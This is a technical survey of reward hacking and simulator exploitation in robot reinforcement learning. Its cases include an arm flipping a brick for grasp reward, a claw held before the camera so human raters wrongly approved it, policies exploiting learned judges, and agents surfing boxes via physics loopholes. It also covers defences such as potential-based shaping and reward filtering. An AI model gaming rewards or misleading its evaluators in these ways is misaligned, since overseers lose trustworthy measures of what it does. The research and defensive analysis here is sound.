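While the team was still designing these reward terms, the arm learned to flip the brick instead of stacking it. Popov and colleagues say the code had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* identifies that point as the bottom face, which rises when the brick turns over. Popov and colleagues don't describe their fix, but the natural one is to measure a point that rises only when the whole brick does. Their evidence is half a sentence and a video, with no count of how often the arm flipped the brick.

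The same sentence lists two other failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick securely but at an angle unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The reward design may not have caused this second failure. With the published weights, holding the brick earns at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over a 150-step attempt, while policies that stack reliably earn over 100. If the weights were similar when the failure occurred, stacking would have earned more, and the learner had failed to get from the point where the grasping reward stopped to the point where the stacking reward began.

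The finished policy stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions. Popov and colleagues also found a way to drop the shaping rewards. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful movement, often with the brick already in the gripper, and the plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough. An arm trained this way has no intermediate reward to exploit, but the method requires a controller or demonstrator that can already do the task.

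### Circling and shuttling

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. As later writers usually tell the story, an early version rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The bicycle went in circles, earning reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal and losing none on the rest. The obvious fix is to penalize movement away from the goal as much as movement toward it is rewarded. The story is an anecdote about an early attempt, not a measured comparison.

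A physical robot did much the same in 2004. Its designer built it from Lego Mindstorms, a construction kit with motors and simple sensors, and rewarded it for staying on a marked path. The robot learned to shuttle back and forth over the first straight stretch instead of following the whole path. Staying on the path had seemed to require following it, because none of the robot's three actions let it stand still, but alternating two of them made it zigzag slowly backwards. Its sensors were too crude for a reward based on progress along the path, so the designer added a reward for selecting the forward action. This is the only one of the five cases so far that ran on hardware, and it is poorly documented, known mainly from summaries that give no measurements.

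Records of this kind are improving. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from across machine learning, with 16 of the accounts supplied by the scientists involved. It mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour.

### Shaping rewards that cannot pay for circling

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to add shaping rewards without creating this trap. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. For the bicycle, it could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

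$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take three states on a loop, A, B and C, with potentials 0, 1 and 2, and set $\gamma = 1$.

| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| C to A | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 |

A hundred laps earn 200 under the first scheme and nothing under the second. Any other loop also earns nothing under the second scheme, because the sum adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure.

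With discounting, the potentials still cancel in pairs. Over $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The shaping reward then changes every policy's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started, so the same policies are optimal with or without it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which adding it changes which policy is best.

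This result fits a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, who proved that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. Almost no pairs of rewards meet this condition, but adding potential-based shaping to a reward never changes how it ranks policies.

Popov's grasping reward would have been safer in this form. Suppose the potential is 0.25 whenever the code classifies the brick as in the air, and zero otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. An arm that flips the brick earns 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475 once, then loses 0.0025 at every later step. Those losses, once discounted, also add up to 0.2475, so flipping earns nothing overall, even though the reference point is still wrong. If attempts stop after a fixed time, as they did here, the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ rewards the arm for finishing in a state of high potential. Designers normally remove this term by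 setting the potential to zero at the end. The proof needs a similar condition when $\gamma = 1$.

The theorem says that adding a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the original reward is faulty. Sims rewarded speed, and falling was a fast way to move, so falling would have remained optimal under any potential he added. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the optimal policy. Flipping the brick still brings an immediate gain, and a learner that explores poorly could get stuck doing that.

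Most terms in a locomotion reward also fall outside the theorem. A penalty on waist rotation, for example, is meant to change which policy is optimal, and a potential-based term cannot do that. Finally, the code has to measure the potential. Popov and colleagues note that locating the bricks on a real table would require extra instruments, and the Mindstorms robot could not measure its progress at all.

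### The claw in front of the camera

Human judgments can replace the reward formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a network to assign rewards that predict the answers, and trained the policy on those rewards. If the network gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1} + e^{R_2})$. For totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73 per cent.

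In one simulated task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, so they approved, and the reward network learned to reward the pose. The team fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge distance. OpenAI described the case when it announced the work, with a picture but no measurements.

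The lines corrected the visibility problem in this task, but they would not help with anything a camera never shows, such as how hard the claw squeezes. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) regard human judgement as the most direct reference to what a task is for. Because human judgement is expensive, teams use it to train cheaper substitutes, as Christiano's team did. If the human judgements miss something, the substitute misses it too, across millions of evaluations.

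### A test that no failure could fail

Robots usually learn hard skills through a *curriculum*, which starts with an easy version of the task and raises the difficulty whenever the policy passes a test, or *gate*. Bora used one to teach the simulated humanoid to lift a leg. The policy had to follow a designed movement, which grew larger whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The movement grew larger seven times, but the robot kept both feet on the floor throughout. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the policy still passed the gate.

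The average had diluted the failure. Suppose one of $n$ joints misses its target by $e^*$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the movement, and no other error exceeds $\epsilon$. Then the average error satisfies

$$\bar{e} \;\le\; \frac{\rho\, e^*}{n} + \epsilon$$

and a gate with threshold $\tau$ passes every failure for which $e^* < n(\tau - \epsilon)/\rho$. In Bora's case, $\rho$ was about 0.3, so the hip added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10, or about 0.03 radians, to the average. If the other joints track perfectly, the gate passes any miss below 10 × 0.25 / 0.3, or 8.3 radians. That is more than a full turn, so no hip error that the robot could physically make would have failed the test. Even a threshold five times stricter would pass a miss of 95 degrees under the same assumption. Adding a rule against falling didn't help either, because a robot with both feet down doesn't fall.

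Bora's replacement uses the largest error on any joint that the movement involves. It also checks the result directly, requiring the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and to rise to a minimum height. Counting how often the original gate blocked an increase would have exposed its fault sooner. The rules allowed one increase about every 42 training iterations, and the increases came every 41 to 44, so the gate had never blocked one and passing it was no evidence of skill.

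Bora argues that training optimises against a gate just as it does against a reward, because the gate selects the policies that pass. The example doesn't quite support this, because the gate never rejected a policy and the policy earned no reward for passing. The gate was a bad measurement, although training could well optimise against a gate that rejected some policies for the wrong reasons.

A gate can also be impossible to pass. At one point Bora's gate required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but at half size the designed movement kept it there for only about 30 per cent. The designer can detect this in one run by playing the movement through the joints without a policy, and can then set the threshold below the measured percentage.

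Another fault arose between training stages because the saved files held the network but not the curriculum's level. A policy that had reached 1.7 metres per second resumed training at 1.0, and its speed limit didn't rise again for 2,000 iterations. The terrain became easier too. The policy was therefore training on a different task, although the reward hadn't changed.

### Foot height from noise alone

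In Bora's training logs, the lifted foot seemed to reach 61 to 69 per cent of its target height. The logs were recorded while the policy's actions included random variation for exploration, and with that variation switched off, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. The random part of the ankle commands was about 40 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees at the hips, and it kept tipping the foot onto its toe. This raised the foot's centre of mass, which the code used to measure foot height, while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, slightly more than half the robot's weight.

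More data would not have corrected this figure, because the average converges on whatever height the noise produces. The fix is to evaluate the policy without exploration noise and to count height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton.

Two more of Bora's measurements were misleading, although no optimisation was involved. One came from a test script that looked for the hardest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, although it was meant to support a claim about every direction. It reported a clean result even though 38 per cent of the robots fell when pushed from another side. The other was the synchronised push test described earlier. With the timing randomised, 3 per cent of walking robots fell after a push of 0.5 metres per second and 47 per cent after one of 2.0, and an apparent weakness on one side disappeared. These measurements come from one simulated robot,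 but the dilution bound and the difference between "at least one direction" and "every direction" hold for any robot.

### Rewards written by language models

Writing rewards by hand takes skill and time, and several systems now use a language model to write them. The best known is Eureka. Wan and colleagues describe how the model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes candidate rewards in Python. The system trains a policy with each reward, ranks the policies by a separate measure of success, and has the model revise the best reward before repeating the cycle. The resulting rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. A successor, DrEureka, adds safety instructions and sets how widely to vary the simulator's physics, so that the policy also works on a real robot.

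The search depends on the separate measure of success, which catches rewards that train useless policies. If that measure has a loophole, the search will favour rewards that lead the policy to exploit it. Krcah's second jumping score, for example, would have ranked the falling poles first. Other systems check even less. Code-as-Monitor uses a model to write code that detects broken constraints while a robot works, and tests only that the code runs. ReKep uses a model to express the robot's goals as constraints between points on objects. According to Wan and colleagues, neither system compares what the model wrote with what the task requires.

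### Rewards from learned judges

Another approach is to have a network score the robot directly from images. Some teams train such a network on robot data, and others use a general vision-language model, which takes images and text, without further training. Wan and colleagues use the term *verifiers* for these networks, human judges and hand-written checks. They find that the easier a verifier's scores are to get and the more frequent they are, the less informative a high score is about the task.

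Learned judges can be very useful. RECAP, which trains a policy using a learned estimate of future success, more than doubled the rate at which robots completed the hardest household tasks in its tests and roughly halved their failures. But learned judges also make mistakes that a person would not. RoboReward, a benchmark for diagnosing such errors, found that leading multimodal models sometimes label a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. GE-Sim 2.0 tested one judge on real video and on neural-network-generated video of the same tasks, and the judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two. Teams that train robots inside generated video therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate there as it is on real video.

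Simple hand-written checks have errors too. Many simulated benchmarks test only whether the objects end up in the right place, so a robot can pass after doing something dangerous on the way. In the benchmarks that check safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Provael, a tool for attacking robot policies in simulation, reports the false-alarm rate of its own test for unsafe behaviour. On the one policy measured so far, the test flagged two of fifty runs in which nobody had attacked the robot.

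How serious a judge's errors are depends on how its score is used. A judge used to sort existing recordings might wrongly pass about one in a hundred. If a team trains a policy on the same judge's score, the policy may learn to produce the kind of clip that the judge wrongly passes. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of clips is therefore weak evidence that its score is safe to use as a reward.

Hardly anyone has measured how much robot policies exploit errors in the judges that reward them. Wan and colleagues, whose search ran to early July 2026, call the question "largely undeveloped". Researchers on language models have plotted how far a system can optimise against a learned reward before true performance drops, but robotics has no equivalent curve and no shared benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit a given judge. Developers report on the robustness of their own reward models. The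 published evidence shows that the judges make errors and gives good reason to expect policies to exploit them, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

Wan and colleagues propose a test that scores the first and last versions of a policy with both the judge used in training and a panel of judges that had no part in it, then divides the panel's gain by the training judge's gain. If the training judge's score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while the panel's rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so the panel confirms only 40 per cent of the improvement. A negative ratio means that the policy got worse by the panel's scores while its reward went up. The test needs only software that teams already have, but a panel of similar networks may make the same mistakes as the training judge, so it would be sensible to add a few human ratings of the final policy.

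Statistical error bars don't solve the problem either. A team can measure a judge's errors on a set of recordings and set a margin that covers, say, 95 per cent of them. That margin is valid only for new recordings of the same kind, and training a policy against the judge changes the kind of behaviour it scores, so the team would have to measure the errors again after each round of training.

### Refusing to learn from suspicious rewards

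One defence that has been tested in experiments filters the experience a learner trains on instead of changing how it is scored. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes this method for algorithms that store each step of experience and train on it many times. Before storing a new step, the program compares the step's reward with the prediction of a reward model already trained on data free of hacking. If the two roughly agree, it stores the step. If they don't, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step and one without. It then runs both policies and scores them with the reward model and critic as they were before this training. If the copy trained with the new step scores lower, the program discards the step.

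In one test task, an agent on a small grid should move a box upward but can collect a false bonus of 5 points at the bottom. A copy that trains on the bonus keeps returning to collect it instead of moving the box. The old reward model assigns no value to this, so the copy scores lower than the other copy and the program discards the bonus. The comparison needs both copies to train for a while. Checking after a single update was unreliable because the policy started to change only once the critic already assigned value to the bonus.

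Researchers tested the filter on four grid tasks and three simulated control tasks with planted bonuses. In one control task, an arm could earn 50 points by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited the bonuses. Across ten runs per task, learners with the filter eventually performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. On the control tasks, training with the filter took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

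The method comes with a guarantee. If the old reward model and critic together estimate every policy's true return to within $\epsilon$, the program rejects any step that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. With rollouts of $n$ steps, $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 100$, $\epsilon_R = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_Q = 1$, this comes to 1.0, so the program is certain to catch only losses above 2. The guarantee also covers one decision at a time. A long series of accepted steps, each slightly harmful, could add up to a large loss.

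Much of the protection seems to come from the clean data. A simpler version, which keeps the first reward model unchanged and drops the filter, matched learners trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, it hacked the reward and performance fell sharply. Without clean data, the full method did no better than an ordinary learner. Clean data was easy to get for the control tasks because random movements rarely triggered the bonuses.

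The researchers also compared their filter with the remedy of Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a penalty to keep a policy close to a trusted one. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the best policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking one. In one grid task, no strength did so in any of the ten runs. In another, at least one strength worked in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how the researchers turned the learned values into a policy. A fixed trusted policy is a poor guide when the best behaviour is very different from it. However, Laidlaw's remedy needs no copies of the learner, and these grid tasks are much simpler than controlling a robot.

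On a physical robot, the filter would need a good model of the robot to run the two copies in, or a great many extra trials. All but one of the tasks used the simulator's true physics for this step. More fundamentally, the filter can reject only rewards that conflict with a model trained on earlier data. The bicycle's reward for approaching the goal would have appeared in that data from the first ride, so the reward model would have learned to score it highly, and the bicycle could have gone on circling.

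## How do controllers exploit errors in a simulator?

Even when a reward measures exactly what the designer wants, a policy can earn it with physically impossible movements. Most robot policies train in a simulator and learn from whatever motion it computes, even when that motion is wrong. If the simulator lets a foot sink into the floor and then forcefully pushes it back out, a policy that uses the push well will outscore one that walks. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the physical robot the *reality gap*.

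Controllers can exploit a simulator even when its average error is small. Suppose the simulated physics is wrong in one state out of every thousand. A robot that moves at random, at 50 steps a second, meets the error about once every 20 seconds, and its designer may never notice. But if the error pushes the robot forward, a policy that keeps returning to that state gets more reward than one that walks without using the error, so training makes the robot enter that state often.

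Part of the reality gap is ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the real world. A policy trained on a simulated floor with slightly too much friction may slip on a real one, even though the error never helped it in training. Exploitation, in which the policy does benefit from an error, is worse because longer training and better algorithms tend to increase it.

### A spring that gains energy

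A simulator computes motion in small jumps of time. The simplest rule for doing so, the explicit Euler method, treats velocity and force as constant during each jump. For a mass of 1 kilogram on a frictionless spring, with position $x$, velocity $v$ and time step $h$, the rule is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n$$

where $\omega$ sets how fast the spring oscillates. The energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. Substituting the two update rules into this formula gives

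$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

so the simulated spring gains energy at every step. To see where the energy comes from, take $\omega = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, and release the mass from rest at $x = 1$. Its velocity is zero, so the first step leaves its position at 1 and the spring keeps its full energy of 0.5. The same step also gives the mass a velocity of −0.1, and with it 0.005 of kinetic energy that nothing paid for.

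The energy gain rises steeply with the frequency of oscillation. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a spring that oscillates once a second gains 48 per cent more energy in one second, while one that oscillates five times a second multiplies its energy about 12,000 times.

Sims ran into this error when he evolved creatures to swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A swimmer is more complicated than a spring, because drag removes energy while the error adds it. But the error grows with the square of the frequency, which would explain why the creatures twitched instead of making large, slow strokes.

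One fix that takes little extra computation is to update the velocity first and use the new value to update the position. The spring's energy then oscillates around its true value without growing, as long as $h\omega$ stays below 2. Many physics engines do this. Sims eventually used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adapts the time step. Halving the time step of the Euler method also helps, but it doubles the computation, and the slower spring's energy still grows by 22 per cent a second.

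### Collisions and overflowing numbers

Simulators also often add energy by mistake when objects touch. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some triggered a fault in the collision code by knocking the corners of two of their body parts together, which threw them into the air.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search reduced the robots to a few cells each. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator set its time step. A policy for a fixed body like the G1's can't remove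 cells, but it can control how fast the feet come down. If a foot moves at 2 metres per second and the simulator takes 200 steps per second, the foot travels 1 centimetre between contact checks.

Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment on stopping aircraft on a carrier deck failed because of how computers store numbers. The search was supposed to find a way to brake an aircraft smoothly with a cable, but it found forces so large that they overflowed the space the computer used to store a number and rolled over to zero. The program therefore recorded almost no mechanical stress and gave a perfect score. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately for a problem he had expected to be hard.

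Other exploits leave no such clue in the scores. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a university laboratory's account of a student project, describes a soft robot whose score rose over the generations and then levelled off, as in a successful run. A video showed that the robot had used a bug in the physics to fly away. Engineers therefore need to watch the robot, but this won't reveal an exploit that only makes a normal-looking gait a little faster. To catch those, they can rerun the finished policy with a shorter time step or in a different simulator. If the return drops sharply, the policy probably depended on the error.

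Each exploit also shows the designer a bug to fix, but fixing them one at a time can take a long time. When William Punch used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists he was working with patched their model, but ended the collaboration when the next search broke a different physical law.

### Surfing on boxes

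Some loopholes come from the rules of a simulated world rather than from faulty arithmetic. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes and ramps. Agents could move these objects or lock them so that the other team couldn't move them. Hiders earned 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite.

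After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

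The "surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground. If it gripped the box beneath it and pushed itself forward, the box moved with it. A real robot standing on a box has nothing outside the box to push against. The designers could have closed the loophole by allowing the force only on the ground, but they left it in and counted surfing as one of six stages of strategy. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. A robot that trains alone has no opponent to limit its exploits.

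Hiders also pushed ramps through the walls and out of the play area, where the seekers couldn't use them. Thicker walls and shorter time steps are the usual remedies for objects that pass through each other. Some hiders ran away from the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. The final version penalized agents 10 points for straying too far, ten times what the hiders earned for each time step that they all stayed hidden.

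At 240 time steps each, 380 million games total about 91 billion steps, roughly 600 times as many as Rudin and colleagues used to train ANYmal to walk. A simulator that seems sound after one ordinary training run may therefore still contain exploits that a longer run would find. OpenAI says that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways, but gives no rate.

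### A policy that fooled its own world model

A simulator can also be a neural network. A *world model* is a network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after each action, and a policy can train inside its predictions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber tried this in *World Models* (2018) with a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that protected it in the world model but not in the real game. Its movements stopped the predicted monsters from firing at all in some runs, and in others put out fireballs that the monsters had already fired.

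The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that when the model's predictions contained very little randomness, the policy usually achieved the perfect score of 2,100 inside the model but did worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. Patching a single bug would therefore not have fixed the problem.

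Part of the remedy is to make the model's predictions more random. A deterministic model makes the same mistake every time, so a policy can learn to exploit it. If the model only sometimes predicts a fireball, the policy can't reliably avoid fireballs by exploiting the mistake, and dodging them works better. However, too much randomness makes the predicted game so hard that the policy learns little from it.

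Robotics teams now train and test policies with world models that generate video. Wan and colleagues warn that a generated video can show a task succeeding where the real robot would have failed, which makes the policy look better than it is. They say a good model needs *outcome preservation*, meaning that a generated attempt should end in the same success or failure as the real one. VeoEval has a person judge each generated attempt, and GigaWorld-1 trains a network to reproduce people's ratings. These checks can catch an unrealistic video, but they don't measure how much a policy learns to exploit a model's mistakes during training. The strongest figures on that question are still Ha and Schmidhuber's, which come from a video game, and the evidence for robots is mostly indirect.

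### How much noise should a simulator contain?

The oldest remedy for the reality gap is to add noise to the simulated sensors and motors. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested it on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors. For each task, they evolved five controllers with no noise, five with the amount they had observed on the real robot, and five with twice that amount. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and gave marks out of 10 for the quality of the simulated behaviour and for how closely the real behaviour matched it.

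| Task and average mark | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles: match with reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Avoiding obstacles: quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Seeking light: match with reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Seeking light: quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The observed amount did best on every measure. The researchers assigned the marks subjectively, and with only five controllers in each group, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Two individual controllers provide stronger evidence than the averages.

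One controller evolved in a simulation without noise and circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees at each wall. In simulation, it could circle forever and scored well. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, and because the controller ignored the sensors on one side, the robot eventually hit things.

The other controller had evolved with double noise to approach a lamp. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on its two sensors was slightly too weak to drive both wheels forward. In simulation, the extra noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side, made little progress and sometimes backed into the wall. The match between its simulated and real behavior scored 2 out of 10. A controller can come to depend on noise that is present in every trial, just as it can on any other feature of the simulator.

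### Varying the simulator between trials

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) concluded that a designer should change the unreliable parts of a simulator from one trial to the next. The designer first lists the few interactions the task needs and models them roughly. The designer then randomizes everything else in each trial, including the amount of noise. A controller that relies on any of these randomized details does well in some trials and badly in others, so the search favours controllers that ignore them. The designer also varies the essential interactions slightly, so that controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

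Jakobi tested the method with a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn toward the side where the lamp had been. The simulator modelled the maze as two separate corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, the simulator moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. In the real maze, the opening to the first corridor would have been behind the robot, but the simulator had a solid wall there. In each trial, the simulator made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high, low or random, so a successful controller had to turn without relying on them. It also varied the width of the corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres and added a random offset that made the wheels pull to one side.

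Jakobi's program had only about 300 lines of code and simulated more than 17 months of robot time in four hours. One of the evolved networks, which performed almost perfectly in simulation, ran on the real robot 60 times and turned the correct way every time. A third of the runs took place in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in training. This is a strong result for such a crude simulator, but Jakobi did not test a controller evolved without the variation, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the variation.

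Training on a real machine can have a similar problem. Jakobi describes earlier controllers that evolved on a physical robot to steer toward a white triangle and away from a white square. They succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in suitable lighting, but failed completely under lamps that flickered at different rates. In Jakobi's simulator for this task, a pixel showing a plain wall returned any brightness from 0 to 13, and one showing a shape returned 14 or 15. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could return any brightness. Controllers that coped with this variation also worked robustly on the real robot under the flickering lamps.

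Modern locomotion research uses the same idea under the name *domain randomisation*. Each simulated robot gets its own values for quantities such as friction, body mass, motor strength and delay. If $\xi$ stands for one set of values and $p$ for the distribution that the designer draws them from, training maximises the average return over all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,G(\pi, \xi)\,\big]$$

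This discourages movements that work only at one exact friction or delay, but it does nothing about errors that all the simulated robots share. Sims's swimmers, for example, would have gained energy by twitching whatever their body mass. It also doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out, such as heat building up in a motor, which caused trouble on one drone with a learned controller.

### Why wide randomisation makes a robot overcautious

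A policy that can't observe which values were drawn has to use movements that are good on average, and a rare fall can lose more reward than many fast steps gain. Suppose a policy sets the robot's acceleration as a fraction of gravity. The feet slip if this fraction exceeds the friction coefficient. The reward is −1 if they slip and equals the fraction otherwise.

On a floor with a known friction of 0.8, the best choice of acceleration is 0.8. If training draws the friction evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, the best choice is 0.6, because at 0.7 the feet slip a quarter of the time and the average reward falls from 0.6 to about 0.28. If training draws it from 0.2 to 1.2, the best choice is 0.2. The real floor's friction is 0.8 in all three cases, so a robot trained on the widest range accelerates at a quarter of what the floor allows.

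A network that remembers recent sensor readings can avoid some of this loss by starting gently and speeding up once its feet have gripped the ground. Even so, Jakobi warns that no reliable controller evolves if the range of variation is too wide. *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2022), a study of robots whose bodies vary between evaluations, notes that evolution can stop making progress when random differences in score outweigh real ones. But it also reports that robots exposed to variation often do better than others even in fixed conditions. Some variation can therefore improve a controller, and the harm comes from choosing a range much wider than the designer's real uncertainty.

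### Measuring the motors and learning corrections

Designers can also make the simulator more accurate. Motors are a good place to start, because the torque at a joint lags behind the command and depends on friction, gearing and electronics that are hard to describe in equations. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) recorded data from the joints of a real ANYmal robot. They trained a network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and velocities, and used it in the simulator in place of an ideal motor. Training then no longer rewards movements that rely on instant torque. The policy also doesn't have to work with motors unlike the robot's own, as it does under wide randomisation.

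The network is reliable only for the kinds of movement in the recordings it was trained on. If training leads the policy to much faster movements, the predicted torques may be wrong in ways that raise the policy's reward in simulation, which is the failure that Ha and Schmidhuber found. Recordings guard against this best when they include movements at least as violent as those the policy will use, but making those movements can damage the robot.

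ASAP (2025), a method for agile humanoid movement, corrects for the robot as a whole. The team first trains a policy in an ordinary simulator, runs it on the real robot and records what happens. It then replays the recorded actions in the simulator and trains a second network to adjust them until the simulated robot moves as the real one did:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

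Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator and $\Delta$ is the learned adjustment. The policy trains further with the adjustment in place, and the team removes it before returning to the robot. Suppose a real ankle moves only 80 per cent as far as the simulator predicts. For a recorded command of 0.5 radians, the network learns an adjustment of −0.1, which makes the simulated ankle as weak as the real one. The policy then learns to command 0.625 radians to get a movement of 0.5, and 0.625 is also the right command for the real ankle.

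Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey describe an earlier, more direct approach on the Khepera robot. Controllers that Stefano Nolfi and his colleagues had evolved in simulation transferred badly, but worked well after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. ASAP needs less time on the robot than training there from the start, but its first policy has to be good enough to collect useful recordings without breaking anything. Its correction is also reliable only for movements close to those the team recorded.

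### A better simulator keeps a bad reward

All of these remedies change the physics that a policy trains on, but not the reward. Sims's tall creatures earned their speed by falling over, which exploited no error in the simulator. Real towers fall too, so the creatures would have scored just as well in a perfect simulator. Randomising the friction would have removed only the falls that depended on a particular amount of it.

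Most of these remedies would probably also fail to remove the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid, since a real waist has a stop to rest against. More accurate physics could even make the problem worse. A twist that depends on a simulator error may fail in the first hardware test, where the team will see it, but one that works under accurate physics and a wide range of conditions will carry over to the robot.

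## Why do learned controllers switch motors between their extremes?

Learned policies often switch a motor between full power in one direction and full power in the other, many times a second. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. It can score very well in simulation. On a physical robot, it wastes energy, wears out parts and sets off unwanted vibrations, as Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues explain in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019).

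Learned controllers switch motors between their extremes partly because simulators model motors inaccurately. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that simulated motors often respond instantly and have no torque limit, so policies come to rely on abrupt changes of torque that real motors can't produce. A better motor model would remove some of these changes. But bang-bang control is optimal for many objectives, even in a perfect simulator.

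### Why full power can be the best command

Suppose a cart has to travel 1 metre and stop, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for one second and brake fully for the next. Accelerating and braking half as hard takes 2.8 seconds instead of 2. Many shortest-time problems have solutions that switch between extremes like this.

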